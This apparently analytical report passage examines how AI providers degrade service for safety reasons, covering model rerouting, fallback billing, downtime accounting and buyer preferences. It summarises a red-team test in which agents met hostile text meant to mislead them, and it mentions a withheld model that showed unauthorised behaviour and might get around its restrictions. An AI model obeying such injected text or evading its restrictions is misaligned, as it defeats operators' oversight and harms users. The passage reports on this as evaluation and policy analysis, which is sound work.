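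The reference to internal use suggests that the pause did not apply to customers, and the news reports don't mention any customer who lost access to tools. The pause therefore provides no evidence of how buyers react when an agent stops. OpenAI published the reason for the pause within about a week of the incident but, according to The Straits Times, did not announce the restart until 23 October.

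OpenAI had used a more limited restriction in August. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, then kept its largest planned training run on hold while smaller runs and evaluations continued.

| Reduction | Who lost what | How people learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex rerouting | Flagged users lost the newer model | Logs at first, then notices in the product |
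| Fable 5 fallback | Flagged requests went to an Opus model | A notice and a label on the answer |
| Fable 5 limits on language-model development | Some users would have received weaker help | The system card; notices only after complaints |
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI's staff lost training and tool use | A public report; news of the restart came three weeks late |

### Billing, downtime and insurance

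A customer can bear part of the cost when a provider reduces service for safety. Under Anthropic's billing rules, the charge depends on when the block happens and which classifier caused it:

| What happens on Fable 5 | What the customer pays |
|---|---|
| Block before any output, for biology, model development or attempts to copy the model | The refused request |
| Block before any output, for other reasons | Nothing |
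| Block partway through an answer | The input and the output so far |
| An Opus model answers instead | The Opus answer, at that model's price |

Anthropic charges for some refusals in order to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and says these refusals are in the categories with the fewest false alarms. A biologist with a legitimate question can still pay for a refusal and then for the Opus answer. Anthropic does give a credit for the extra processing when a second model has to read the conversation from the beginning.

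Whether a reduction counts as downtime depends on how the contract measures service. If a customer's program calls Fable 5 directly, automatic fallback is off until the customer sets it up, and a flagged request returns status code 200, the usual code for success, with the reason for the refusal in a separate field. Anthropic also marks the response when its software has retried the request on another model. OpenAI returns a "cyber_policy" error if it temporarily revokes a customer's access to GPT-5.3-Codex. A program that counts only errors would therefore count OpenAI's restriction but not Anthropic's.

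Suppose a customer sends 1,000 requests. The chosen model answers 960, a fallback model answers 30, the provider refuses six with a success code, and four fail because of a server error. These invented numbers support three different claims about the same service:

| What counts as working | Result |
|---|---|
| No server error | 99.6% |
| An answer from any model | 99.0% |
| An answer from the chosen model | 96.0% |

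If a provider promises 99.5% availability and counts only server errors as failures, it has met its promise even though 4% of requests did not get an answer from the model the customer chose. The invoice company should therefore ask for a separate figure for each service level, and for a reason code that its gateway can read.

The published billing rules do not settle how service agreements treat such a reduction, or who pays if it causes a missed deadline. A buyer would have to check the definition of downtime, the exclusions and the limits on liability in its own contracts. It is also unclear whether any insurer charges less, or any auditor gives a better rating, for an agent whose lower service levels have been tested.

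Providers can also leave the customer to build the degraded level. OpenAI advises developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to pause ambiguous or high-risk changes until a person approves them, and to block actions when review is unavailable. The developer then has to pay for the reviewers and accept the delays.

### Will buyers prefer an agent that never degrades?

Buyers have some reason to choose an agent that never degrades. They notice every payment the agent delays but may never learn which of those payments would have gone wrong. The widespread use of bypass mode suggests that many programmers make this choice when the software allows it. A provider that adds restrictions could then lose customers to one that doesn't, especially if most of the damage from an incident falls on other people.

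Better models could strengthen this preference. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to run 72 scenarios in which an agent encountered hostile text meant to mislead it, with ten attempts at each. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex, failed in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. Anthropic's newest models failed in an average of 0.09% of attempts in bypass mode and none in auto mode.

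In these scenarios, automatic review made a large difference for GPT-5.6 Sol and almost none for the Claude models, so a buyer of a Claude model could reasonably question the need for the extra check. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, though, and OpenAI has since released a new version of its review system. The tests also didn't cover outages, absent approvers or altered tools, which even a perfectly obedient agent cannot prevent.

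However, a provider may be unable to sell a model at all without a limited level. Anthropic had previously offered models as capable as Fable 5 only to a few vetted partners because of the danger of misuse. It says it can sell Fable 5 to the public because of the safeguards. Without the fallback, most customers would have had no access to a model this capable.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra entirely, so customers do not have even a restricted version. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI also had to limit unauthorised behaviour, and the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A restricted version might have earned money, but OpenAI would first have had to show that a more persistent model could not get around the restrictions.

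Some ordinary products already restrict their agents. OpenAI's personal agent Dots works in the background but needs the user's confirmation for important actions such as purchases, according to The Geek's *OpenAI открыла доступ к персональному ИИ-агенту Dots подписчикам ChatGPT Plus*. OpenAI includes Dots in several paid ChatGPT subscriptions, so subscription sales can't show whether buyers like the confirmations.

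AWS argues that intermediate levels are commercially useful because most teams now choose between full access, which is risky, and read-only access, which wastes most of an agent's value. It gives no figures for either claim, and it sells the software that enforces its levels.

No public sales data appear to compare the same agent with and without degraded levels. Anthropic may have some relevant evidence, since Fable 5 users can choose between a weaker model and a pause when a classifier flags their request. But the weaker model is the default, so many users may keep it without actively choosing it. A fairer test would be to ask new users to pick one option, then record how many later change the setting or cancel their subscription.
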